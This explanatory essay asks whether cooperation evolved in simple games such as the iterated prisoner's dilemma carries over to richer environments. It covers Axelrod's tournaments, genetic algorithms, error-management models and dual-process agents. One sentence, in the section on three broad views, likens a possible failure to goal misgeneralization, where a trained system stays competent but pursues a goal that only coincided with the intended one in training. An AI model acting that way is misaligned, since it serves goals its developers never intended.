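# Does cooperation evolved in simple games carry over to open-ended environments?

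## Games, evolved strategies and the ways a setting can change

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play games and leave more copies of themselves the more they earn. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use it to ask how cooperation, which requires individuals to give something up, can survive competition. In their simulations, the population often ends up cooperating. But the games are small, typically with two players, two moves and a fixed table of payoffs. An open-ended environment has none of these limits, and nobody has listed its situations or useful actions in advance. Researchers disagree about how far cooperation that evolves in small games carries over to such environments.

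### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for each combination of moves. Both get R if they both cooperate and P if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A situation with this conflict, among any number of parties, is called a social dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

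The donation game reduces all this to two numbers, a cost c and a larger benefit b. A cooperator incurs the cost to give the partner the benefit, while a defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023, *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*). The table below shows the general form, the donation game, and the values that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used for a large computer tournament in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

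| What happens | Payoff to the player | Donation game | Harper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | b − c | 3 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | S | −c | 0 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | T | b | 5 |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 1 |

In the donation game, R + P equals T + S, so a player's total payoff over a long relationship depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on when. The tournament values lack this property (3 + 1 is 4, while 5 + 0 is 5), so results for the donation game do not necessarily hold for every prisoner's dilemma.

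When the game is played once, each player has a reason to defect and no reason to cooperate. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because a partner can respond in later rounds, but the players must not know which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) explain why in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players have no reason to cooperate in a known last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Modellers therefore assume a continuation probability, w, that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is two at w = 0.5 and ten at w = 0.9.

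### A strategy as a short list of probabilities

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for each possible history of play. Always-defect defects whatever the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after S or P. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported its unexpected success in simulated evolution in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

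All three are memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely, apart from its opening move. In the column heads below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's.

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
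| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in the last two columns, but this changes how they respond to mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they copy each other's defections in a long run of retaliation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players defect together for one round and then return to cooperation. However, win-stay, lose-shift does worse than tit-for-tat against always-defect, because it cooperates again after every round of mutual defection and so gives away a benefit every second round. Intermediate values are also possible. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates after the other player cooperates and sometimes cooperates after the other player defects.

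No payoff appears anywhere in these rows. The input is the outcome of the last round, the output is a probability, and R, S, T and P play no part in choosing the move. The mathematics keeps the two apart just as cleanly. When two memory-one strategies meet, their eight probabilities determine how often each of the four outcomes occurs in the long run. If v(CC) is the share of rounds in which both cooperate, and so on, then the average payoff that LaPorte and colleagues derive is

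A = R·v(CC) + S·v(CD) + T·v(DC) + P·v(DD).

The strategies determine how often each outcome occurs, and the payoffs only weight those frequencies in the score. Changing R, S, T and P therefore changes the score but not the moves.

Win-stay, lose-shift looks like an exception because its description in words mentions payoffs. Taken literally, the description fits a player with an aspiration level between P and R, who repeats a move that pays more than this level and switches after one that pays less. While the payoffs stay fixed, this player makes the same moves as the four-number strategy, so an observer could not tell them apart. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level is 2, and every payoff then triples. Mutual defection now pays 3, so the payoff-watching player counts it as a win and keeps defecting, whereas the four-number strategy goes back to cooperating.

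*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes the usual arrangement as having two time scales. Individuals play repeated games with fixed strategies over the short time scale, and update those strategies over the long one according to what the strategies earned.

### When tit-for-tat holds out against always-defect

A short calculation in the donation game makes the separation concrete. Take a population of tit-for-tat players. Any two of them cooperate in every round, so each earns b − c per round over an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. A lone always-defect player gains b from its partner in the first round. From then on both sides defect and it earns nothing more. Tit-for-tat holds out if the newcomer does no better than the residents:

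(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

If w is 0.5, a relationship lasts two rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, w is above the threshold of 0.33, and tit-for-tat resists invasion because residents earn 4 while a defector earns 3. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, the threshold rises to 0.83, which is above w. Residents then earn 0.4 and a defector earns 1.2, so selection spreads defection through the population. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move whatever the values of b and c, so it does not adapt when a change in payoffs favors defection.

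Cooperation may still fail to evolve when the condition is met. Always-defect is stable against tit-for-tat at any value of w, because a single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in the first round and gets nothing back. Above the threshold, a population of either strategy can persist, and which one appears depends on the starting population and which mutants arise.

### How a genetic algorithm finds strategies

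When strategies can remember more than one round, there are far too many to compare by hand. Genetic algorithms, which the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological inheritance, search through them by breeding strategies. Axelrod (1987) gave the classic demonstration in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Axelrod first encoded each strategy as a string of letters. Three rounds with four possible outcomes each make 64 possible recent histories, and the string holds a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) for each. Six more letters supply an imaginary history for the strategy to respond to in the opening rounds. The seventy letters allow 2⁷⁰ strategies, roughly 10²¹. Axelrod began with twenty random strings and scored each by having it play 151 moves against each of eight opponents. He chose these eight from the 62 entries to his second tournament because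 a rule's results against them accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores.

The program then assigned matings by score. A string with an average score got one, a string one standard deviation above the average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Each pair of parents produced two offspring by crossover, in which the program cut both strings at the same place and recombined the pieces. Mutation then flipped about one letter for every two strings. Axelrod ran the cycle for fifty generations and repeated the experiment forty times. Most of the evolved strategies resembled tit-for-tat, and 95% of the time they made the choice it would have made.

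In another ten runs he had the twenty strings play one another, so the opponents evolved too. Cooperation fell at first, because defection is the best response to a partner who doesn't react to what the other player does. It recovered after ten or twenty generations, as strategies that reciprocated began to do well with one another.

This kind of selection shapes only the letters that are used in play. Some three-round histories hardly ever occur against a given set of opponents, and Axelrod pointed out that the letters for those histories can settle at whatever value the population's ancestors happened to share. An evolved string therefore specifies a complete strategy, but parts of it are there by chance and no opponent has ever tested them.

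Later work has kept the same scheme but expanded its components. Harper and colleagues evolved lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines (rules that move between a few internal states as play proceeds). By default, they evolved forty individuals over 500 generations. Their neural networks take seventeen inputs: the partner's first two moves, the last two moves of each side, running totals of cooperation and defection, and the round number. As in the earlier work, the inputs do not include payoffs.

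### What a new setting can change

A strategy used outside the setting where it evolved may face different opponents, a different ratio of benefit to cost, higher or lower stakes, different available actions, a longer or shorter relationship, or different information about what has happened. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it acts. These six kinds of change affect an evolved strategy differently.

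A change of opponents is the only change in setting that a memory-one strategy necessarily responds to, because new opponents produce different histories. Those histories can also trigger responses that were not tested during evolution. In eleven of Axelrod's forty runs, the population evolved rules that did substantially better than tit-for-tat. These rules defected on the first move and used the reply to identify the one opponent of the eight that they could exploit. Axelrod thought they were probably not very robust in other environments.

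Whether tit-for-tat can hold out against always-defect depends on the ratio of benefit to cost and the length of the relationship (w ≥ c/b), but tit-for-tat uses neither to choose its moves. The threshold also differs between strategies. In an endless donation game, always-defect averages b/2 per round against win-stay, lose-shift, because it collects b every second round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn b − c each per round, so their strategy needs b ≥ 2c, which agrees with the equilibrium conditions that LaPorte and colleagues cite. At b/c = 1.5, tit-for-tat can hold out if w is at least 0.67, but win-stay, lose-shift cannot, however long the relationship lasts.

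A larger change in the payoffs creates a different game. For example, if S + T exceeds 2R, a pair does best by alternating, with one cooperating while the other defects, and a strategy that insists on mutual cooperation earns less than it could. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) covers all symmetric games with two players and two moves, and maps which memory-one strategies evolution is most likely to produce in each class.

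Raising the stakes by multiplying every payoff by ten leaves c/b unchanged, so the theory predicts that the same strategies will be stable. Axelrod's selection rule would also be unaffected, because he measured success in standard deviations. Only an agent that responds to the size of the payoffs, such as the player with an aspiration level, has a reason to behave differently.

Adding actions to a game makes it unclear what counts as the same strategy. *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment* (Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) adds a third move, in which players give up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's. Other models let players abstain. With three moves, each round has nine possible outcomes, but a strategy defined by four numbers, one for each outcome of the two-move game, doesn't specify how to respond to the other five. Someone has to choose those responses before the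 strategy can play the new game.

Which strategy does best also depends on what players can observe and when. Random errors hurt tit-for-tat more than win-stay, lose-shift, as the accidental defection above showed. *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that win-stay, lose-shift does best only if the players move at the same time. In simulations where they take turns as donor and recipient, generous tit-for-tat does best.

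### Two kinds of transfer and three expectations

Whether cooperation carries over can mean two things. One is agent transfer, meaning that an agent formed in one setting still cooperates when placed unchanged in another. Harper and colleagues evolved a sixteen-state machine in tournaments with random errors, then entered it unchanged in a tournament without them, where it came fifth of 176 by median score. It averaged 2.92 points a turn, close to the 3 that steady mutual cooperation earns each player. A high score does not prove cooperation, but Harper and colleagues also say that the top performers in general never defect first. Only the error rate changed, so the example covers transfer only between similar settings.

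Prediction transfer is the question of whether what a game predicts, when used as a model, also evolves or is learned in a richer setting. García and van Veelen tested the theoretical prediction that no cooperative population stays safe from invasion forever. Among tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. Once they are common, always-defect can exploit them and invade. Populations should therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen wrote algorithms to detect these transitions in noisy simulations and found that the simulations agreed with the theory. This too is a modest step, from equations to a simulated population that plays the same game.

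Either kind of transfer can occur without the other. Tit-for-tat, moved to the world where b/c is 1.2 and w is 0.5, still cooperates with anyone who cooperates, although it could not have persisted there against defectors. A repeated game might correctly predict that robots which meet repeatedly will evolve to help each other, even though a strategy encoded as a string of seventy letters could not steer a robot.

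Researchers hold three broad views. One is that reciprocity carries over because the same dilemma recurs in different forms and the same kind of strategy keeps working. Another is that evolved cooperation is a heuristic that worked where it evolved and that agents follow regardless of why it worked, so it may fail in a new setting. This failure would resemble goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The third view is that carryover depends on the breadth of selection, so agents that evolve across many partners, payoffs and games will cooperate in unfamiliar ones, but agents that evolve in a single game will not do so reliably.

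## The case that reciprocity carries over because the same dilemma recurs

Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton made the best-known case for the first view in a 1981 article in *Science*. Axelrod extended it to legislatures, trench warfare and arms control in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The argument assumes that many situations share the structure of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that reciprocity takes little ability, because a player only has to recognize its partner and notice a defection, and that a strategy that does well against varied opponents will also do well against new ones. If these premises hold, a reciprocator rarely needs a new strategy in a new setting, because it can already handle the problem it meets there.

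### The two tournaments

For his first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, so two programs that always cooperated would each earn 600 points a game. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504. The top eight programs never defected first, except that some did in the last couple of moves, and all eight averaged at least 472. The best of the others averaged 401.

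Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in a match, since it defects only after the partner has. It won on total score because it drew cooperation from most programs, while greedier ones set off long runs of retaliation.

Axelrod then held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. He had circulated his analysis, so the entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won and why. Games now ended at random, so nobody could plan a defection for the last move. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again and it won again. This was a modest test of agent transfer, because an unchanged strategy faced new opponents, many of them written by people who had studied it. But Rapoport had chosen the strategy himself. Axelrod did not obtain similar strategies without a human designer until 1987, when he used a genetic algorithm.

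Other strategies carried over less well. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defected on the first move to see whether the other player would retaliate. If the other player ever did, Tester backed down and played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected on every other move. Since Tester never defected twice in a row, tit-for-two-tats never punished it.

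Axelrod also simulated future tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. The bottom third of programs had almost disappeared by the fiftieth generation. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that defected first, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs and died out once they were gone. Tit-for-tat kept its lead throughout and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations, so its success did not depend on weak opponents. However, the simulation did not include mutation, so tit-for-tat never played against a strategy that had not been in the tournament.

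### Does the dilemma recur?

Axelrod sets few conditions for calling a situation a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs have to fit the definition, but the players can receive different kinds of benefits, as when a journalist gets an inside story and an official gets favorable coverage. The players don't have to be rational or even make conscious choices, so the model can cover habits, bureaucratic routines and the behavior of bacteria.

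His most detailed example is the "live and let live" system on the Western Front in the First World War. Opposing battalions often faced each other for long periods across a few hundred yards. Between major battles, many avoided doing serious harm as long as the other side did the same. They left ration parties alone and fired at predictable times and places. When one side broke the understanding, the other often retaliated two or three times over. Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, and the outgoing soldiers explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

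One objection is that an analyst who is free to choose the players, moves and payoffs can find the dilemma almost anywhere. Axelrod took his history from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had drawn on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all 57 British divisions. Axelrod, not Ashworth, described the truces as a prisoner's dilemma, and that description holds only for the local units. At the national level, Axelrod regarded the war as close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

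The best reply is that the model also explains when the truces appeared and when they ended. They were common in static trench warfare, where the same units kept meeting, and rare in other wars. They broke down when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches, because battalions could no longer choose to return the other side's restraint. Soldiers could pretend to shoot at the enemy, but they could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof.

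This is reasonable evidence of prediction transfer, although it comes from one case that Axelrod interpreted after the fact. It is not evidence of agent transfer, because the soldiers understood their situation and, as Axelrod acknowledges, worked out their strategies deliberately. They also came to care about the men opposite them, which he treats as a change in the payoffs, whereas the tournaments kept the payoffs fixed.

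A second difficulty is that two games can rank the outcomes identically and still differ in whether reciprocity survives. Axelrod showed that if neither always-defect nor a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade a population of tit-for-tat players, no other strategy can. Comparing their total payoffs with those of the residents gives two conditions on w, the probability of another round:

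w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the donation game, both fractions equal c/b, so a single threshold was enough. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3. If R falls from 3 to 2.6, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the second fraction rises to 0.92. When w is 0.9, tit-for-tat can therefore last in the original game but not in the new one. So finding the same dilemma in a new setting isn't enough to show that reciprocity will last there.

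The basic model also does not let players make binding commitments, learn about each other from third parties, leave the relationship or change each other's payoffs. Axelrod argues that a simple model brings out features that the details of a real case would hide, and that researchers can add complications later. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) discusses several such extensions, including players who move at different times, players who offer hostages as a guarantee, and social networks. These extensions let the theory cover more situations, but each one requires someone to specify a new game.

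### What a reciprocator must be able to do

A reciprocator has to know whom it is dealing with and what that partner did last time. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that even bacteria can manage this. Bacteria respond to chemicals in their surroundings, including those other organisms produce, and they can inherit these responses. Their behavior also affects the survival of the organisms around them. A microbe that interacts with only one other organism doesn't need to tell partners apart.

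Axelrod and Hamilton acknowledged that their argument has limits, since bacteria probably cannot tell where a harmful change came from. A bacterium that released a toxin in response to another's could not aim it at the offender. The toxin might instead harm nearby cells that had done nothing, and would do less to deter the offender.

They also discussed a species of sea bass whose members have both male and female organs. The fish pair up and take turns laying eggs, which takes more resources than fertilizing them. Pairs tend to separate if they do not share the roles evenly. This looks like reciprocity, but the exchange may stay fair because either fish can leave, which players in the basic model cannot do. Clear cases of reciprocity in animals have since proved rare, which suggests that its requirements are harder to meet than they look.

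A more general objection is that, outside the tournament, an agent has to judge for itself whether an act was a defection and who was responsible. In the tournament, the computer told each program which of two moves its partner had made. One British officer recalled a salvo that landed while British and German soldiers were standing in the open. A German climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Tit-for-tat can't take account of an apology or distinguish the infantry opposite from the gunners behind them.

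Axelrod tested a simple version of this problem by rerunning the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread each of its partner's moves. Defection became more common, but tit-for-tat still came first, because a second mistake could end a run of retaliation and restore cooperation. Reciprocity can therefore survive occasional errors. But the players only had to tell two known moves apart, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar action does harm.

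### From varied opponents to new ones

Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when future rounds matter enough. The best response to a player who always defects is to defect from the start, but the best response to one who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is never to defect. A player can't know at the outset which of the two it is facing. The third premise therefore depends on which opponents are common, and it could be wrong in a new population.

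Axelrod tested whether tit-for-tat's win depended on the mix of opponents by building six variants of the second tournament, each giving extra weight to a different type of opponent. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. This is good evidence that its win did not depend on one particular mix, although all six variants reused the same pool of entries. Axelrod also thought tit-for-tat might have benefited from its reputation, because other entrants expected to meet it and designed their programs to cooperate with it. Programs designed without tit-for-tat in mind might cooperate with it less. Later tournaments with far more opponents have produced different winners.

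The philosopher Peter Danielson raises a different problem in an encyclopedia article on artificial morality. He writes that tit-for-tat's success shows only that playing it is rational if enough others do. Infinitely many strategies have this property in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Danielson (2002) also notes, in *Competition among cooperators*, that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure. So populations that face the same dilemma in different settings may settle on different ways of handling it.

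Axelrod's answer is that cooperation has an advantage in getting started. Suppose w is 0.9 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a population of defectors, each earns 10 points per relationship. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, because it loses the first round, but 30 against another tit-for-tat player. If a share p of its relationships are with its own kind, it does better than the defectors when

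30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which means p must be greater than 1/21, or just under 5%. A small cluster of reciprocators can therefore invade a population of defectors. A cluster of defectors cannot do the same to a population of reciprocators that already resists lone defectors. Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet, which lets cooperation rise and keeps it from falling back.

The ratchet is weaker than it sounds because Axelrod counted a strategy as an invader only if it earned more than the residents. This leaves out unconditional cooperators, whose spread by chance begins the cycles that García and van Veelen studied. The cluster argument gives a good reason to expect reciprocity to appear in many settings, but not to expect it to persist in them.

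### Building machine ethics from evolved cooperation

Some philosophers hoped to use the same approach to design ethical machines. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built simulated agents that constrained their own pursuit of gain and did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games. He wanted them to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where players can't retaliate in a later round, so he let the agents inspect each other's decision rules before moving. A conditional cooperator, for example, cooperates only with players whose rules would lead them to cooperate with it.

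Danielson's tournament also included Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Chicken is a useful test because a good response in the prisoner's dilemma can be a bad one here. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, S is 1 and P is 0, and the partner always defects. A player who also defects gets 0, while one who cooperates gets 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting was the better choice. Danielson therefore devoted part of the book to flexible players and to acquiescence.

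This takes the idea beyond a single game, but Danielson still specified the games and gave the agents a reliable way to read each other's rules. He did not test what they would do if they had to discover the available actions themselves or if a partner could disguise its rule. In his encyclopedia article, he describes work on simple agents in simple games as proof of basic concepts and distinguishes it from attempts to build agents for more realistic settings such as the internet. He also warns that simulations can contain assumptions that are hard to identify and criticize.

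Don Howard and Ioan Muntean had a more ambitious plan for moving beyond the game. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2014), they proposed using genetic algorithms to develop agents with stable dispositions modelled on the virtues. The starting population could include moral rules, but the agents would do more than follow them. Howard and Muntean hoped they would find creative responses to new situations. They described the model as only prospective, so it offered no evidence that such agents would cooperate in any setting. In later work, they combined neural networks with evolutionary computation and proposed that agents learn moral patterns from data on human behavior. Those agents would learn good conduct from human examples rather than through reciprocity with each other, which leaves open whether a disposition evolved through repeated play would survive a change of setting.

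Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen assessed this family of methods in *Moral Machines* (2009). They called evolution and learning "bottom-up" approaches, in contrast to "top-down" ones, which turn an ethical theory into rules. They thought bottom-up methods worked best when the system had one clear goal. They expected these methods to have much more trouble producing a clear course of action when there were several goals or when information was confusing or incomplete. They therefore favored combining the two approaches. The book reports no experiment in which an agent evolved in one game had to act outside it.

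## The case that evolved cooperation is a heuristic fitted to its setting

Researchers who regard evolved cooperation as a heuristic start from how selection produces a strategy, whereas Axelrod asked how well one strategy would do across many settings. Selection preserves the rules that had the highest average payoff under past conditions. A rule can do this without representing why it works, and a rule that doesn't check whether those conditions still hold often takes less computation. If conditions then change, the agent keeps following the rule because the rule doesn't refer to them.

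The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers." In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argue that natural selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behavior to a specific situation. Individuals act on whatever mechanisms they have inherited. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses taste as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and human taste buds directed people toward them. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries and often harmful, but human taste buds have not changed. If taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious.

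On this view, an evolved tendency to cooperate, like the taste for sugar, can persist where it is no longer useful. It can also be missing in settings where it would help.

### Why cooperating by default can pay

Delton and Krasnow (2014) give an everyday example. At an airport, you decline to share a cab with a man you expect never to see again. He turns out to be the chair of the department where you hope to get a job. You would have lost little by sharing the cab even if you had never met again, but refusing lost you the job. When people can't reliably tell whether they will meet someone again, it makes sense to risk the smaller mistake, which is to cooperate.

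A donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 illustrates this argument. Suppose every partner plays tit-for-tat, and some matches last ten rounds while others last one. An agent that also plays tit-for-tat earns 2 a round, or 20 in a ten-round match. An agent that always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, 17 less in total. In a one-round match, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3, so defecting gains only 1.

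Now suppose the agent can't tell which kind of match it is in and has to treat them all alike. If a share r of matches are repeated, cooperating by default pays more when

20r + 2(1 − r) > 3,

which means r must be greater than 1/18, or about 5.6%. The table gives the average payoff per match for both defaults, and for an agent that always knows which kind of match it is in.

| Share of matches that are repeated | Cooperates by default | Defects by default | Always knows |
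|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 11 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 18 | 3 | 3 | 3.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.18 | 3 | 3.17 |

Where half of all matches are repeated, an agent that cooperates by default does almost as well as one that always knows whether a match is repeated. The knowledge adds only 0.5 a match, so if acquiring it lowers the agent's payoff by more than that, selection favors the agent that doesn't check. If that agent moves to a world where one match in a hundred is repeated, it keeps cooperating and earns less than a defector. The knowledge would now add 0.99 a match, but the agent has no way to get it. The loss is larger in the other direction, since an agent that defects by default earns 3 when it could earn 11 if it is moved to a world where half of all matches are repeated.

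This example describes a single agent that does not change. A population that stayed in the second world would evolve, and defectors would spread, so cooperation would carry over only at first.

### Generosity toward strangers in a simulated population

Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby turned the error-cost argument into a simulation in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011). They wanted to explain why people in experiments often give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet again.

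Each simulated generation had 500 agents, which the program paired at random. Some pairs played a single round and others played a repeated game of unpredictable length. Before choosing, each agent saw a number, called a cue, that was higher on average in repeated games. The ranges for the two games overlapped, so no cue was conclusive about which game the agent was in. The agent then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs for 10,000 generations.

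In the first set of simulations, the agents formed the most accurate beliefs possible. They knew how common each kind of game was and combined this with the cue using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each agent inherited one probability of cooperating if it believed the game was one-shot and another if it believed the game was repeated. Only these two probabilities could evolve. Delton and colleagues started the first near 0 and the second near 1, the best values according to conventional theory.

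The probability of cooperating in a game believed to be one-shot started near 0 but rose as the agents evolved. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all games repeated, agents that believed their game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% of the time when they averaged ten. With clearer cues, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, but agents that held it still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

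These results roughly match the calculation above. The 16% chance is far above the 5.6% threshold for ten-round games and also exceeds the 12.5% threshold for five-round games. The 7% chance is only just above the ten-round threshold, so the advantage of cooperating is small, which may be why the probability settled near the middle.

In the second set, Delton and colleagues made agents defect whenever they believed the game was one-shot, but let the amount of evidence they needed for that belief evolve. The agents came to need a great deal of it. With modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Selection had favored less accurate beliefs because the resulting errors did the agents little harm.

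The result held across most of the conditions the team tried. It also held when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and their partners never forgave a defection, a combination that makes long relationships less valuable. One-shot cooperation failed to evolve mainly where benefits were small and repeated games were short, and reciprocity itself has trouble evolving in those conditions.

None of these runs moved an agent to a new world. The generosity was beneficial on average where it evolved, so it was not a mistake there. The model adds a mechanism to the heuristic view, in which each agent inherits a number that past frequencies have set and that it cannot revise. Suppose an agent from the 96% condition entered a world where one game in a hundred was repeated. Its inherited probabilities and its innate estimate of how common each game is would stay the same, so it would cooperate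 in about 97% of one-shot games.

### How much depends on rigid agents

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, make two criticisms of this model. One is that the evolved behavior matches that of an unbiased rational agent. With a 16% chance of gaining 17 and an 84% chance of losing 1, cooperating has a positive expected payoff, so an agent that knew the odds and maximized its expected payoff would also cooperate. Cooperation in one-shot encounters therefore does not show that the agent has a built-in bias. It also does not show that the agent is following a heuristic, because a rational agent and a rule-follower behave alike until the odds change.

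The other criticism is that the simulated agents are unusually rigid. They can reciprocate only by playing tit-for-tat, and they can't change course when they learn that a relationship is continuing. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, had already allowed strategies other than tit-for-tat and found that one-shot cooperation did not reliably evolve. Zimmermann and Efferson let agents change course and reached the same conclusion.

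In the earlier example, flexibility greatly reduces the loss from mistaking a repeated match for a single encounter. Suppose an agent defects in the first round and, if there is a second, cooperates from then on. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second while its partner retaliates, and earns 2 in each of the remaining eight. Its total is 18, compared with 20 for an agent that cooperates throughout, so the mistake lowers its total by 2 instead of 17. Cooperating first is then better only if more than one match in three is repeated. In Delton and colleagues' main example, the chance of repetition was 16%, so this agent would do better to defect first. Against a partner that never forgives a first defection, the old threshold would apply again, so the result depends on who else is in the population.

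This criticism weakens the explanation of human generosity more than it weakens the heuristic view. It suggests that evolution produces unconditional generosity toward strangers only in agents that can't correct an early mistake. Always-defect is just as rigid, since it never starts to cooperate, no matter how long a relationship lasts. A more flexible agent would be less likely to fail in a new setting, but its flexibility would also have evolved under particular conditions. For example, the agent that defects first relies on partners who forgive.

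### When agents can pay to think

An agent might avoid the problem by working out what kind of situation it is in. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Bear and Rand (2016) asked when selection would favor an agent that does this. Their agents can act on intuition, which gives the same response in every game, or give up some of their payoff to deliberate and learn which game they are in. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restate and extend the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*.

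An encounter has future consequences with probability p and is otherwise a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When there are future consequences, mutual cooperation gives each player b − c and any other outcome gives them nothing. The cost of deliberating is drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, because people sometimes have time to think and sometimes don't. Each agent inherits an intuitive response and a limit on the deliberation cost it will accept.

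Only two strategies are stable. Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate. "Dual-process cooperators" cooperate by intuition, but when deliberation is cheap enough they use it to identify one-shot games and defect in them. They can persist only if p is greater than c/b. Deliberation saves them c in the share 1 − p of encounters that are one-shot, so the most they will pay for it is

T = c(1 − p).

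This is the value of knowledge from the table, where c was 1 and half of all matches were repeated, giving 0.5.

With b = 4, c = 1 and deliberation costs between 0 and 1, selection favors dual-process cooperators once p reaches about 0.3. At that point they deliberate in 70% of encounters and so cooperate in 30% of one-shot games. At p = 0.9, they deliberate in only 10% of encounters and cooperate in 90% of one-shot games. Agents that evolved where cooperation was more reliably beneficial therefore deliberate less, and will do worse if they move somewhere it rarely is. An agent that evolved at p = 0.9 would deliberate only when the cost was at most 0.1, even in a world where deliberating was worth almost 1.

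Evolution can favor a crude intuition even when a better one would be no harder to build. Bear and colleagues modeled agents whose intuition could pick up some information about the game without a payoff penalty. When p was high enough, selection favored agents that ignored the information and cooperated anyway. Suppose intuition is right 75% of the time, 60% of games have future consequences (p = 0.6), and everyone else cooperates in those games. An agent that defects whenever its intuition signals a one-shot game saves 1 point in the 30% of encounters where the signal is right, but loses 3 points in the 15% where it is wrong. On average it gains 0.3 and loses 0.45 per encounter, so it does better to ignore the signal. The same signal might be valuable in a new setting, but the agent has evolved not to use it.

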